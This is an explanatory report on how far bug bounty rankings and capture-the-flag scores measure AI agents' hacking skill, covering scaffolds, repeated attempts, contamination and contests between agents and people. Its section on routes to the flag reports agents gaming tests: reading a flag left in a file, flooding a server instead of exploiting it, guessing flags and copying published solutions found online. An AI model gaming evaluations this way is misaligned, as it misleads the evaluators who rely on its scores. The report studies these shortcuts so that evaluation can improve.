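# Measuring AI hacking skill with bug bounty and capture-the-flag results: validity and generalisation

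## What do bounties, contests and leaderboards record, and what is inferred from them?

Bug bounties and capture-the-flag contests are two of the main ways hackers show what they can do. A bug bounty programme is an organisation's standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of security flaws in its systems. In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), competitors attack software that the organisers have deliberately weakened. They prove success by submitting a secret string, the flag, which only a break-in should reveal. Leaderboards rank those who do best. These practices developed around human hackers. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021) dates the contest at the DEF CON security conference to 1996.

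Researchers and companies now enter artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the same contests and programmes, and often treat the results as a measure of how well the systems hack. For instance, the AI system XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard at HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for other organisations. According to CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, this raised the question of whether language models could now replace human bug hunters. Answering that question from a ranking takes several inferences, each of which can be wrong independently of the others.

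### One flaw on a website

A customer logs in to a website, sees a list of her invoices and clicks one. Her browser sends the invoice's number to the server, which returns the document without checking that it belongs to her. The page looks normal because it lists only her own invoices, but a request with a different number would return another customer's. This example comes from MITRE's *CWE-639*, an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that make software insecure.

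The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone break the software's security rules. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern a worldwide register of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, define a vulnerability as a weakness that attackers can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Behaviour with no security impact should not count, so printing invoice totals in the wrong typeface would be an ordinary bug. An exploit is whatever makes use of the flaw, in this case a request for somebody else's invoice.

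A bug class is a general type of vulnerability. CWE-639 covers any system that hands out records according to a key the user can change, whatever the product or programming language. The sample code in the entry guards against a different class, SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into an input field, so a tester who looked only for SQL injection would pass the page as safe. Classes also nest, with CWE-639 sitting beneath the broader "incorrect authorization" and above a narrower variant concerning database keys. MITRE notes that the relation between two common names for this sort of flaw still needs investigation. Whether a newly found bug is of a new kind therefore depends in part on how finely the classes are divided.

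The missing check is a zero-day as long as the site's maintainers don't know about it. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *zero day attack* as an attack that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability. Once the flaw is public, it becomes an N-day, according to TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability*. This matters a lot for testing AI because a published flaw may have a description, a fix and a working exploit online, all of which could be in a model's training data.

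### What happens to a report

Someone who finds the invoice flaw can report it to a vulnerability disclosure programme (VDP), which does not pay for reports, or to a bounty programme, which does. A VDP names the systems in scope, explains how to report, and promises not to take legal action against finders (HackerOne, *VDP vs BBP*). It usually rewards them with thanks and recognition (HackerOne, *Understanding Public and Private Bug Bounties and Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*). The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2024), treats bounties as an optional addition to the disclosure platform it runs for federal agencies. An agency that wants a bounty programme sets and funds the payments itself.

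The report then goes through triage, in which the recipient checks whether it is real, new, in scope and serious. Platforms often do the first check. At Intigriti, a bounty platform, the triage team tries to reproduce the flaw, compares it with the programme's scope, and can close the report as a duplicate if someone else reported the same vulnerability first. Reports that pass go to the client, whose acceptance triggers payment (Intigriti, 2025). Clients may repeat the checks. In its *HackerOne Process*, the software company GitLab instructs its engineers to "trust but verify" the platform's validation and rule out reports that describe an intended feature before calculating a severity score.

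The effect of a report on the hacker's reputation depends on how the report is closed. According to HackerOne's *Report States*, a hacker gains seven points for a resolved report and at most two for a duplicate. A report that contains valid information but calls for no action, often because the organisation accepts the risk, adds nothing. The hacker loses five points for a report without a reproducible problem and ten for spam.

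Triage decides whether a report is useful to the organisation that receives it, so a rejected report can take as much skill as an accepted one. Someone who independently finds the missing invoice check a day after the first reporter has shown the same ability, but their report is a duplicate. The same applies to someone who finds a real flaw on a server that the programme left out of scope. The resulting record lists the reports that recipients accepted, on targets the reporter chose.

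### Puzzles and live services

CTFs come in two main formats. In a Jeopardy contest, organisers write separate puzzles in categories such as web, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form). A web puzzle built on the invoice flaw might hide the flag in another customer's invoice. A program checks each submitted flag, so the contest needs no judges. In an attack-defence contest, each team gets a copy of the same network, whose services contain vulnerabilities, and has to patch it and keep it running while exploiting the other teams' copies. In *Cybersecurity Knowledge and Skills Taught in Capture the Flag Challenges*, Švábenský, Čeleda and colleagues (2020) counted 969 events listed on the website CTFtime between January 2012 and October 2020, of which 86% were Jeopardy and 12% were attack-defence.

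The Jeopardy format suits automated testing because every puzzle stands alone and has one checkable answer. Janse van Rensburg and Baker consider it more game-like and less representative of real security work than attack-defence, but add that organisers can largely make up for this by choosing suitable challenges. They also describe contests in which entrants attack real software to find unplanted flaws. These are closer to a bounty programme with a time limit, so the label "CTF" alone does not show whether the flaws were planted.

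In both contests and bounties, the tester may or may not have the source code, and success rates with and without it measure different tasks. With the code, someone examining the invoice site can read the database query and see that nothing ties the invoice to the customer. Without it, the tester has only the running site, and must suspect the problem from outside and confirm it from the server's replies. Source code can also mislead, because a check that seems to be missing from one file may exist in another. According to Janse van Rensburg and Baker, easier CTF challenges may supply the program or its source, while harder ones offer only access to a remote service. XBOW's founder told CyberScoop that it starts from a web address and perhaps some login credentials.

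### Whose score it is

A language model on its own produces text. To attack anything, it also needs hacking tools, a budget of time or money, and a scaffold, which is software that lets the model run commands, keep notes and try again. Together these make up the agent, and any score measures the whole agent. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a test on simulated networks, lists its entries as pairs of scaffold and model, such as Claude Code with Opus 4.7. Each entry gets 150 steps for a web task, 500 for a task that involves moving through an internal network, and two hours for either kind of task.

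A joint exercise by government AI institutes tested how much the parts around the model matter by changing them one at a time on two collections of CTF tasks, InterCode and Cybench. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that success rates fell when the testers removed either the scaffold's tool for running Python programs or its tool for running shell commands, even though both languages remained installed on the machine. The two unnamed models found workarounds, but without the Python tool, the amount of text they processed on InterCode rose about 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other.

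Results also varied between attempts at the same task. One model solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 39. Many studies therefore report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, its pass@1 is 0.30 and its pass@10 is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97.

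The effect of the scaffold varies, however. *CyberPersistBench* (2026), which tests whether an agent can keep its foothold in a system after breaking in, ran the model GLM-5.2 in two scaffolds, and it completed 64 of 203 tasks in one and 66 in the other. In some other pairings of model and scaffold, the scaffold's safety policy blocked every attempt at certain tasks. The researchers dropped those tasks from the total, leaving 181 in one case and 197 in another.

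The effect of spending is also uneven. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) replayed full logs of what agents did and saw as if each task's budget had run out at 80 cents. Success on Cybench rose with the budget, but on a benchmark of defensive work the runs that cost more did not reliably do better. In the government exercise, returns flattened before a million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), and one model used up its whole allowance on tasks it never solved. Extra budget helps an agent that has a workable approach but too little time to finish it. Nobody can say in advance whether an agent is in that position, so a score is hard to interpret without its scaffold and budget.

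### From a flag to a claim about skill

Suppose an agent captures the flag in the invoice puzzle. People who cite such results usually want to draw a broader conclusion, which they reach through a series of claims, each of which depends on the one before.

| Claim | In the invoice example | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| This agent got this score | The agent submitted the correct flag | People chose its targets, filtered its reports or helped along the way; the total keeps only the best of many attempts |
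| It earned the score by exploiting flaws | It reached the other customer's invoice through the missing check | It remembered the flag, guessed it, or found it elsewhere in the test environment |
| It would do so on other targets | It would find the same missing check on a site with a different design | The tasks are too alike, or too close to the training data; the new target needs other tools or a larger budget |
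| It would find unknown bugs | It would find the flaw in working accounting software that nobody suspects | A puzzle guarantees that a flaw exists and confirms success; real software does neither, and offers far more to search |
| It would find unfamiliar kinds of bug | It would recognise a weakness that no catalogue describes | All its successes so far belong to known classes |

A break removes the support for the claims further down, but they may still be true. An agent that recited a flag from memory might still be able to find zero-days, and a confirmed zero-day is evidence of that ability regardless of the agent's puzzle results. The last three claims all concern transfer, which is success on tasks that differ from those the agent was trained or tested on, and the tasks differ more with each claim.

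Total scores alone seldom show where the inference from score to skill fails. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers on AI agents that carry out simulated attacks. It concluded that pass-or-fail scores cannot separate real capability from a good fit to the benchmark, and that CTF-style tests tend to overestimate what agents can do in practice. Results broken down by type of task are more informative. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues, 2026) gave partial credit for each stage of a challenge, and the best model it tested completed 35% of the stages on average. That model did well on common types of challenge and worst on tasks that called for nonstandard discovery or long adaptation. Newer models may well score above 35%, but the unevenness is more informative than the average, because an average can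 rise through gains on familiar challenges alone.

### Three questions about validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did, because they had to show that a score on a test of intelligence or anxiety reflects the trait. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) traces the modern idea of construct validity to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. Validity is how well the evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a score, so it depends on the conclusion as well as the test. The invoice puzzle may be good evidence that an agent can exploit a common web flaw but very poor evidence that it can find zero-days.

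CTF tasks cover only part of hacking skill. Švábenský and colleagues searched 15,963 published solutions for keywords from a standard security curriculum and found a great deal about cryptography and network security but little about human weaknesses such as susceptibility to deception. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a test can be perfectly repeatable and still leave out much of the skill.

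Testing whether a score predicts real results means comparing it with performance in actual use (*Measurement Without Validity*, 2026). For hacking, the question is whether agents that capture more flags go on to find more real vulnerabilities, under conditions similar enough to make the comparison fair.

Factors other than skill can affect a score. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls this "construct-irrelevant variance" and gives the example of an AI tool that raises people's marks through fluent or wordy prose. In hacking, possible sources include leaked answers, a well-chosen target and a programme that accepts trivial reports. Budget is harder to classify. It is part of the agent, but for someone comparing two models, a difference in spending is a distortion.

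A measure can pass these tests for people and fail them for a language model. People don't remember thousands of solved puzzles word for word, so a competitor who solves a new web challenge during a contest has very probably worked it out, and can use the same reasoning on a real site. But CTF players publish step-by-step solutions, or write-ups, and by October 2020 CTFtime alone listed 23,517 of them for 12,952 challenges. Training data drawn from much of the public web may include most of these. Contamination, the presence of a test's tasks or solutions in the training data, can let a model solve a challenge from memory instead of by reasoning. Some developers train on write-ups deliberately. He and colleagues list a model named Cipher that was trained on 300 write-ups from the practice site Hack The Box. Holding people and models to identical rules doesn't solve the problem, and *Comparison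 requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that applying the same procedure to both is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid measurement.

People also learn to hack by studying write-ups, so a model's training on them does not by itself invalidate its score. Much depends on what the model retained. If it learned to test whether a server checks who owns a record, it can use that technique on sites it has never seen, and its score is some evidence about other targets. It could get the same score by memorising the flag or the exact steps for one puzzle, but then the score would not be evidence about other targets. In both cases, write-ups cover only kinds of flaw that somebody has already described, so the score does not show whether the model can find unfamiliar kinds of bug.

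## How is a capture-the-flag score produced, and what does it say?

A capture-the-flag score is the share of challenges for which an agent submitted the right flag. Evaluators choose the challenges, decide what the agent may see, set the number of attempts and a spending limit, and write the program that checks the flag. Each of these decisions can change the score even when the model stays the same.

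### Setting up the test

Most test sets reuse challenges from past contests. These come with a working flag and a record of how people did, but often also with published solutions, which a model may have seen in training. Live contests avoid this problem because the organisers write new challenges. Anthropic has entered its model Claude in at least seven security competitions, and relies on the challenges being new to rule out the possibility that Claude had already seen the answers.

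Developers can also commission new challenges. In *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester*, XBOW's founder, de Moor (2024), says the company commissioned 104 from penetration-testing firms, whose staff attack clients' systems with permission. At the time of the test, no model could have found a solution through a web search or trained on one. This would no longer be true once the challenges and their solutions circulated.

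The choice of challenges also limits which skills a score can measure. XBOW's challenges draw heavily on a standard list of common web risks. In April 2025, the training platform Hack The Box and the research group Palisade held a contest between AI agents and people on 20 puzzles that focused on cryptography and reverse engineering, according to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025). An agent could do well on one set and badly on the other.

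A score depends on the agent's access as much as on the challenge. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) describes matches between teams that each had one defending and one attacking agent. The defending agent logged in to its machine with the administrator's password, while the attacking agent got only the opponent's network address. Hints also affect scores. Cybench, a widely used set of 40 tasks, has an optional mode that breaks each task into guiding questions, and a score with that help is not comparable to one without it.

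The effects of attempts, scaffold and money are hard to separate afterwards. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes how an independent developer entered an agent in NeuroGrid, which Hack The Box ran in November 2025. A free model solved eight of the 36 challenges, and stronger models in the same scaffold solved ten more. The developer then solved five more by working interactively with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a code editor, and three more with the same model in the scaffold Claude Code. Switching to OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.1 on the last day added four.

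These counts cannot rank the models, because each new set-up was mostly tried on challenges that the earlier ones had left unsolved. The fifth-place finish of 0ca's entry reflects the whole sequence of set-ups, including the developer's decisions about when to switch. 0ca's reluctance to spend money on hard challenges also limited the result, and 0ca regretted it after Codex solved two of them.

Finally, a program compares the submitted string with the flag and gives no credit for a near miss. In the matches that Balassone and colleagues ran, agents broke into the opposing machine in 13 of 46 attempts. Six of them went on to find the flag for an ordinary user account, and one found the administrator-only flag. A count of flags would therefore miss seven successful break-ins. A count can also err in the other direction, because an agent can find a correct flag without using the intended exploit.

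### Repeated attempts and small samples

To estimate pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, researchers run each challenge several times. If an agent makes n attempts and c of them succeed, the usual estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures.

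If a model solves a challenge in three of ten attempts, its pass@1 is 0.30. Pass@5 is the probability that at least one of five attempts picked at random from the ten is a success. There are 252 ways to pick five attempts, and 21 of them include only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

The simpler formula for independent attempts, 1 − 0.7⁵, gives a lower figure of 0.83. It would be correct if the agent's true success rate were 30%. But 30% is only an estimate from ten attempts, and with an estimated rate the simpler formula gives a result that is too low on average. The formula with combinations is right on average, though a single result can still be far off. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, which puts the true pass@5 between 0.29 and almost 1.

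Two agents with the same pass@1 can also have very different results at higher k, because more attempts help only on challenges the agent has some chance of solving. An agent that always solves half the challenges and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 0.50, and so does an agent that solves every challenge half the time. At five attempts, the first agent still scores 0.50, while the second scores 0.97.

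Counting the best of several attempts is reasonable in a CTF because the flag checker automatically identifies the one that worked. Someone testing live software would have to work out which of five reported flaws is real.

Each attempt also uses up some of the budget, so the score depends on how the tester divides the money. Suppose a $2 attempt succeeds 30% of the time and a longer $10 attempt succeeds half the time. With $10 to spend, the same agent scores 83% if the tester runs five short attempts and counts any success, but 50% if the tester runs one long attempt. It is useful to report the average cost per solved challenge alongside the score. With $2 attempts, that would be about $6.70 if the agent keeps trying until it succeeds.

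The number of challenges also limits precision. If an agent solves half of a 40-task benchmark, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or about 0.08. The 95% margin is roughly 15 percentage points either way, so the agent's success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 385 tasks. Rerunning the same 40 tasks does little to help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how the agent does on those 40.

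When two agents attempt the same tasks, comparing their results task by task is more precise than comparing their separate margins of error, because both face the same easy and hard challenges. But if a few authors with similar habits wrote the tasks, 40 tasks carry less information than the formula assumes.

### How hard is a challenge?

Contest organisers often base a challenge's points on how many teams solve it. At Codegate, an international contest in Seoul, the points fall as more teams solve a challenge, so a team earns the most for a hard one that no other team solves, as the ZDNet Korea reporter 김 (2026) explains in *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경*. Suppose every team solves the same five challenges, which end up worth 100 points each, and one team also solves a sixth worth 1,000. That team scores 1,500 points and the others score 500, although it solved only one more challenge.

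This scoring system treats a challenge as hard if few teams solve it, although teams may skip a challenge because it looks tedious or appears late. Using the points to grade an AI system also assumes that challenges few people solve are hard for a model.

Cybench grades the difficulty of its tasks by the time the first human team took to solve them, which ranges from a few minutes to about a day. That gives a common unit for tasks from different contests. However, the fastest time in a field of 400 teams will tend to be shorter than in a field of 40, even on the same challenge. The first-solve time also depends on whether a strong team started on the challenge straight away and how many people worked on it. Most teams took longer or never finished, so a first-solve time of two hours does not mean the task takes a typical professional two hours. An hour of human work may consist of searching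 that a program does in seconds, or of finding one idea that a model never produces.

Human difficulty ratings predict agents' performance to some extent. At NeuroGrid, AI teams solved 42.6% of the challenges rated very easy and 20.1% of those rated easy, according to Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*. Human teams' solve rate also fell, from 19.1% to 5.9%.

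The ratings are much less reliable for individual challenges. In 0ca's entry, the free model solved a hard programming challenge, while none of the models solved a web challenge rated easy. No AI team solved a medium-rated challenge that required breaking a compiled program. 0ca suspects that the tools are the problem on that type of challenge, because a debugger's long output uses up the limited amount of text that a model can process at once. If so, a better debugger interface would make the challenge easier for the agent but not for people.

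A newer problem with ratings based on human results is that the people now use AI too. According to 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, combining several AI models decided who won Codegate 2026. A challenge that is easy for models will then have many solves and an early first solve, however hard it would be for an unaided person, so old and new ratings are no longer comparable.

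### The main test sets and their ceilings

The best-known test sets moved from student puzzles towards professional ones. InterCode-CTF took its challenges from picoCTF, a contest aimed at high school students. NYU CTF Bench drew 200 challenges from CSAW, a student competition that New York University organises. Cybench took its 40 challenges from four harder contests. Unlike the challenges in these sets, XBOW's were new when XBOW's agent first attempted them.

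Agents scored near the maximum on the easier challenge sets early. Success on InterCode-CTF rose from 40% to 95%, which Balassone and colleagues attribute to prompting. On Cybench, 0ca reports scores of 20% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025 and 86% for Claude Opus 4.5 ten months later. The 86% figure cannot come from a single pass over all 40 tasks, because 34 solves would be 85% and 35 would be 87.5%. It must be an average over several attempts or exclude some tasks, so part of the rise may reflect a change in method, but 66 points is far too large a rise for sampling error to explain.

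Developers have released several generations of stronger models since then, and the best agents of December 2026 probably score even closer to 100%. Agents are nearing the maximum score on harder tests too. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the UK AI Security Institute's most difficult simulated network.

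XBOW's 2024 result is dated by this standard, but it shows how hard it is to compare a fast agent with people under a time limit. Five professional testers had 40 hours to attempt 104 challenges. The most senior solved 85%, the next best solved 59%, and the five together solved 87.5%. XBOW's agent also solved 85%, finishing in 28 minutes without human help. It beat every tester on the easy and medium challenges but came second to the senior tester on the hardest ones.

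The testers had forty hours for 104 challenges, or about 23 minutes each. Their scores therefore reflect their pace as well as what they could solve, and some of them might have scored higher with more time. The agent's speed also does not measure its cost, since a company can run many copies at once.

A test set can no longer separate strong agents once they solve nearly all of its tasks. If one agent solves 38 of 40 tasks and another solves all 40, the gap could easily be due to chance, and the two tasks that separate them may be faulty or just unusual. Even the agent with the perfect score could still have a failure rate of about 7% on similar tasks. Such a set also can't show how fast agents are improving, because an agent twice as capable could score barely any higher. Cost and time per solve can still distinguish agents that solve everything, and a sudden drop in score would still show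 that something had broken.

In the April 2025 contest, five of the eight AI teams solved 19 of the 20 challenges, yet the best of them finished just outside the top 20 among 403 human teams, according to CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut*. Because so many teams solved nearly every challenge, the ranking depended largely on whether they solved the last one and how quickly they solved the others. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports that one AI team spent about 500 hours building a system, while another spent 17 hours on prompts for existing models. This preparation contributed to the scores but is not counted in the contest time.

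### Agents against people

NeuroGrid is the comparison that most clearly favours people. Hack The Box published its analysis in March 2026, but the contest took place in November 2025, so the models in it are now about a year old. Over 72 hours, 120 AI teams and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one of the 36 challenges. The best human team solved all 36, including three that no AI team solved. The best AI team solved 32.

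People supervised the AI teams, so their scores don't show how well the agents would do alone. For example, 0ca solved no challenge by hand, but noticed when the agents stopped and prompted them to try another approach. An agent that needs such prompts will score lower without supervision, perhaps much lower on long challenges.

Comparing the best team from each group favours the humans, who had eight times as many teams and so far more chances to produce one exceptional result. The 36 to 32 comparison shows that some people could still do things that no AI team managed at the time, but it is weak evidence about the average team on either side.

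Hack The Box reports that, on average, AI teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human teams. The company divided the AI solve rate by the human one for each challenge and averaged the ratios, which gives rarely solved challenges a lot of influence. For example, if AI teams solved one challenge 60% of the time and another 3% of the time, and human teams solved them 50% and 0.5% of the time, the ratios would be 1.2 and 6. The average ratio would be 3.6, although the AI teams solved only about 25% more in total.

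Casual entrants pull the human average down too. More than half of the human teams that tried a challenge never solved one, compared with just over a quarter of the AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and the human teams 16%, a ratio of about 1.7. Among the top 5% of each group, the ratio is also about 1.7 by the company's averaging method.

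AI teams were about 1.4 times as fast as human teams overall, and about 4.1 times as fast within the top 5%. These figures use the median time among teams that solved a given challenge, so failing a challenge does not make a team look slower. The comparison also cannot include the three challenges that no AI team solved. An AI team could therefore be much faster on every challenge it solved and still finish behind, as the best AI team did.

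Codegate 2026, held in July, is better evidence about agents working alone. The Korean university KAIST and the contest's organisers built an "AI hacker" that competed in the final without human intervention. *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승* (김, 2026) reports that it finished 18th in the general division and second in the junior division, which is for individuals under 19. Twenty human teams had reached the general final, and the two divisions together drew 3,333 entrants worldwide. The agent competed as an invited guest and could not win a prize.

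The same agent thus looked outstanding or mediocre depending on the opposition. Its rank also changed during the 24-hour general final, from 18th after an hour to seventh after four hours, then briefly higher, before it finished 18th. An early place overstates an agent's strength if it solves easy challenges quickly and then stalls. Early rankings can also mislead because teams delay submitting answers. The organisers told Kim that many teams had solved challenges but were checking their answers before submitting them. The strongest human teams also used AI, so the final compared one autonomous agent with people using AI, not with unaided humans.

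One agent's result in one contest is weak evidence about agents in general. KAIST's system may have used weaker models or had a smaller budget than the leading teams. The result does show that having a capable model was not enough to match the best combinations of people and models that summer.

Later contests mostly involve such combinations. According to Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, 54 teams, including 17 of the top 25, registered agent accounts in its large 2026 event for company teams. Agent accounts submitted only 4.2% of all flags, but this may understate their part in the work, because a person can submit a flag that an AI tool helped to find. The company does not conclude that agents caused the high places, because strong teams may be quicker to adopt new tools.

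The same event shows how teams in a contest between people can approach the maximum score. Fifteen teams solved every challenge in 2026, up from two in 2024, and the median solve came 13.8 hours into the contest, down from 26.1. AI probably contributed, but the challenges, the entrants and their preparation also changed. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that the drop in median solve time reflects when useful work happened and doesn't measure how skilled anyone became.

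A human team from the South Korean company AUTOCRYPT used AI to win the car-hacking contest at DEF CON 34 in August 2026, beating a field of 83 teams (Walford, 2026, *AUTOCRYPT Wins 1st Place DEF CON 34 Car Hacking*). *AUTOCRYPT Secures First Place at DEF CON 34 Automotive Hacking Competition* (ThreatCluster, 2026), which is based on the company's announcement, reports that the team ran several AI agents to look for vulnerabilities and completed all the challenges in 25 of the 50 hours. The team had come third the year before, but the result does not show how much the agents contributed and how much the people did.

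According to Georgia Tech, Blue Water, a team with nine members from the university, won the conference's main contest with 578,103 points, against 454,797 for the runner-up. The contest ranks teams using whatever tools they brought, so its scores don't measure the performance of people alone.

Some organisers no longer try to separate human and AI performance. A South Korean government contest that held its award ceremony on 2 December 2026 gave finalists four Korean AI models, and one task required them to build an agent that would solve security problems by itself (안 (2026), in *과기정통부, 2026 AI 해킹방어대회 시상식 개최*). Contests like this measure how well people build and direct agents, which is a different skill from the one KAIST's entry tested at Codegate.

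### Attack and defence

Attack-defence contests add another difficulty because success can reasonably be defined in several ways. In an early example from February 2025, Anthropic's Claude came tenth of 28 teams in an eight-hour defensive qualifier. The organisers' attackers were less aggressive towards Claude than towards the human teams, so its ranking overstates how well it defended.

Balassone and colleagues avoided that imbalance by giving both sides the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, in 23 15-minute matches on Hack The Box. Both teams had identical vulnerable machines, and each had one agent attacking and one defending, which gave 46 results for each role. The researchers tested whether agents are better at attack or defence, and the answer depended on how they defined a successful defence.

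| Outcome | Runs out of 46 | Share | Difference from initial access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained initial access | 13 | 28.3% | – |
| Defender patched at least one vulnerability | 25 | 54.3% | significant (p = 0.02) |
| Defender patched and kept the service fully available | 11 | 23.9% | not significant (p = 0.81) |
| Defender did both and the opponent never got in | 7 | 15.2% | not significant (p = 0.21) |

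The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if attack and defence had the same true success rate. Defence has a clear advantage when patching the vulnerability is enough to count as success. But defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the vulnerability and broke the service they were supposed to protect. Requiring the service to stay up removed more than half of their successes and eliminated the advantage.

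The lack of a significant difference does not show that attack and defence were equally easy. Under the strictest definition, the 95% interval runs from a defensive lead of about 4 points to an attacking lead of about 30. The significant result is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers treated all 46 runs as independent. The two teams in a match faced the same kind of machine, and an easy or hard machine could affect both, so the runs provide less information than 46 separate trials would.

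The researchers also tightened the definition of success only for defence. An attacker needed only a first foothold to count as successful. If success required capturing a user flag, the attack rate would fall to 6 of 46, or 13%, close to the 15.2% under the strictest definition for defence. If it required the administrator's flag, only one attack would count.

The short matches probably hurt attackers more, because they had to find a way in before they could look for flags. People also sometimes stepped in to redirect the agents, so even these results were not purely autonomous. Under the contest's own scoring, 12 of the 23 matches ended in a draw. Only three of the 11 wins came from capturing flags, and the other eight went to the team whose own service had less downtime.

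## Did the agent exploit the flaw or get the flag another way?

A correct flag earns the same score however the agent got it. Even in the invoice puzzle, there are several ways to get the flag besides the one the author intended.

| Route to the flag | In the invoice puzzle | What the flag is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Intended exploit | The agent changes the number in its request and reads another customer's invoice | Skill with this kind of flaw |
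| Another real exploit | The agent gets into the database through a flaw the author overlooked | Skill with a different kind of flaw |
| Exposed flag | The agent opens an unprotected file in which the author left the flag | Thorough searching |
| Recall | The model repeats the flag from a solution in its training data | Memory |
| Lookup | The agent finds a solution online during the test | Skill at searching the web |
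| Guess | The agent assembles a likely flag from words in the puzzle's description | Luck |

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its past tests and found that agents had used several of these routes. Agents had read one Cybench flag in a configuration file, where someone had left it by accident. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit published vulnerabilities, and one of its tasks was to make a server hang by sending it a specially crafted request. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, which is not evidence that the model could exploit the vulnerability.

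Every model that CAISI checked tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench task, but none succeeded. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that eight of 13 open-source hacking agents reported an incorrect flag on at least one challenge, for example because they mistook similar-looking text for the real flag. A flag checker rejects such answers, so they do not raise scores.

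Hamin and Edelman of CAISI report that agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs and at least 4.8% of the logs from CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench. The AI tool that searched the logs may have missed other cases.

Recall and lookup both depend on published solutions, but they need different remedies. Cutting off internet access prevents lookup but not recall of solutions seen in training, and it also takes away a normal working tool. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has deliberately given agents internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. However, the agent may find the challenge's solution online. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results that reveal the benchmark's name, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. A page about a technique would also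 help a real attacker, but a real attacker would find no published walkthrough for a website that nobody has broken into yet.

### Old challenges and live contests

If published solutions raise agents' scores, agents should do worse on challenges too new to have any. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) tested this in *CTFusion* with two agents, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, each combined with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All six combinations attempted 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, which reuses contests from 2017 to 2023, and entered five online contests in July and August 2025. They had three tries at each challenge and about $3 to spend on each try.

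Lee and colleagues registered one team for the live contest because six accounts would have cluttered the public scoreboard. With a shared account, each agent could have seen which challenges the others had solved, so the researchers put a relay between the agents and the contest's website. The relay showed each agent only its own progress and forwarded only the first correct flag for each challenge.

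The agents succeeded in 156 of 1,080 attempts on the old challenges (14.4%) and 66 of 1,056 on the live ones (6.3%), and every combination did at least twice as well on the old set. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The six combinations faced the same challenges, so the attempts are not independent, but even if each challenge counts only once (180 old and 176 live), the gap is about 2.5 standard errors.

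The live challenges may have been harder. NYU CTF Bench comes from a student competition. CTFtime weights contests by participation, results and community votes, and these weights are a rough guide to difficulty. They average 31.6 for the old contests and 39.6 for the live ones. Two of the five live contests raise the live average, and the other three have weights of about 24.5. In SekaiCTF, one of those two, five of the six combinations went unranked, presumably because they solved nothing. Without SekaiCTF the live rate would still be below 8%, so one very hard contest does not explain the gap.

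However, a weight applies to a whole contest, and a contest with a low weight can still contain hard puzzles. Lee and colleagues accept that they cannot separate difficulty from contamination. Matching old and live challenges by the share of human teams that solved them would be a better test. The three models ranked in the same order on the old set as in the live contests, so the inflation, whatever its cause, did not change which model looked best here.

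In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web search tool to measure how often it looked up answers. Its success rate on the old challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. In the logs, they found 71 cases in which the agent used a published answer. It copied the flag itself in 63 of them and followed a written solution in the other eight. In one case, it read the flag from a software package that distributes the benchmark.

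These cases could account for the whole gain. With search, the agent's successes across the three models rose from 68 to 130 out of a possible 540. If each of the 71 cases was a separate success, only 59 remain, fewer than the 68 without search. This does not show that search made the agent worse at hacking, because some cases may be repeated tries at the same challenge, and the agent might have solved others without help.

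The 71 cases also don't show how often agents look for answers unprompted, because the prompt required the agent to begin with a web search. Lee and colleagues defend this requirement by saying that human players also start by searching. That is true in contests, but there players find material on techniques and no solution to the challenge itself, whereas a search on a seven-year-old challenge turns up the answer.

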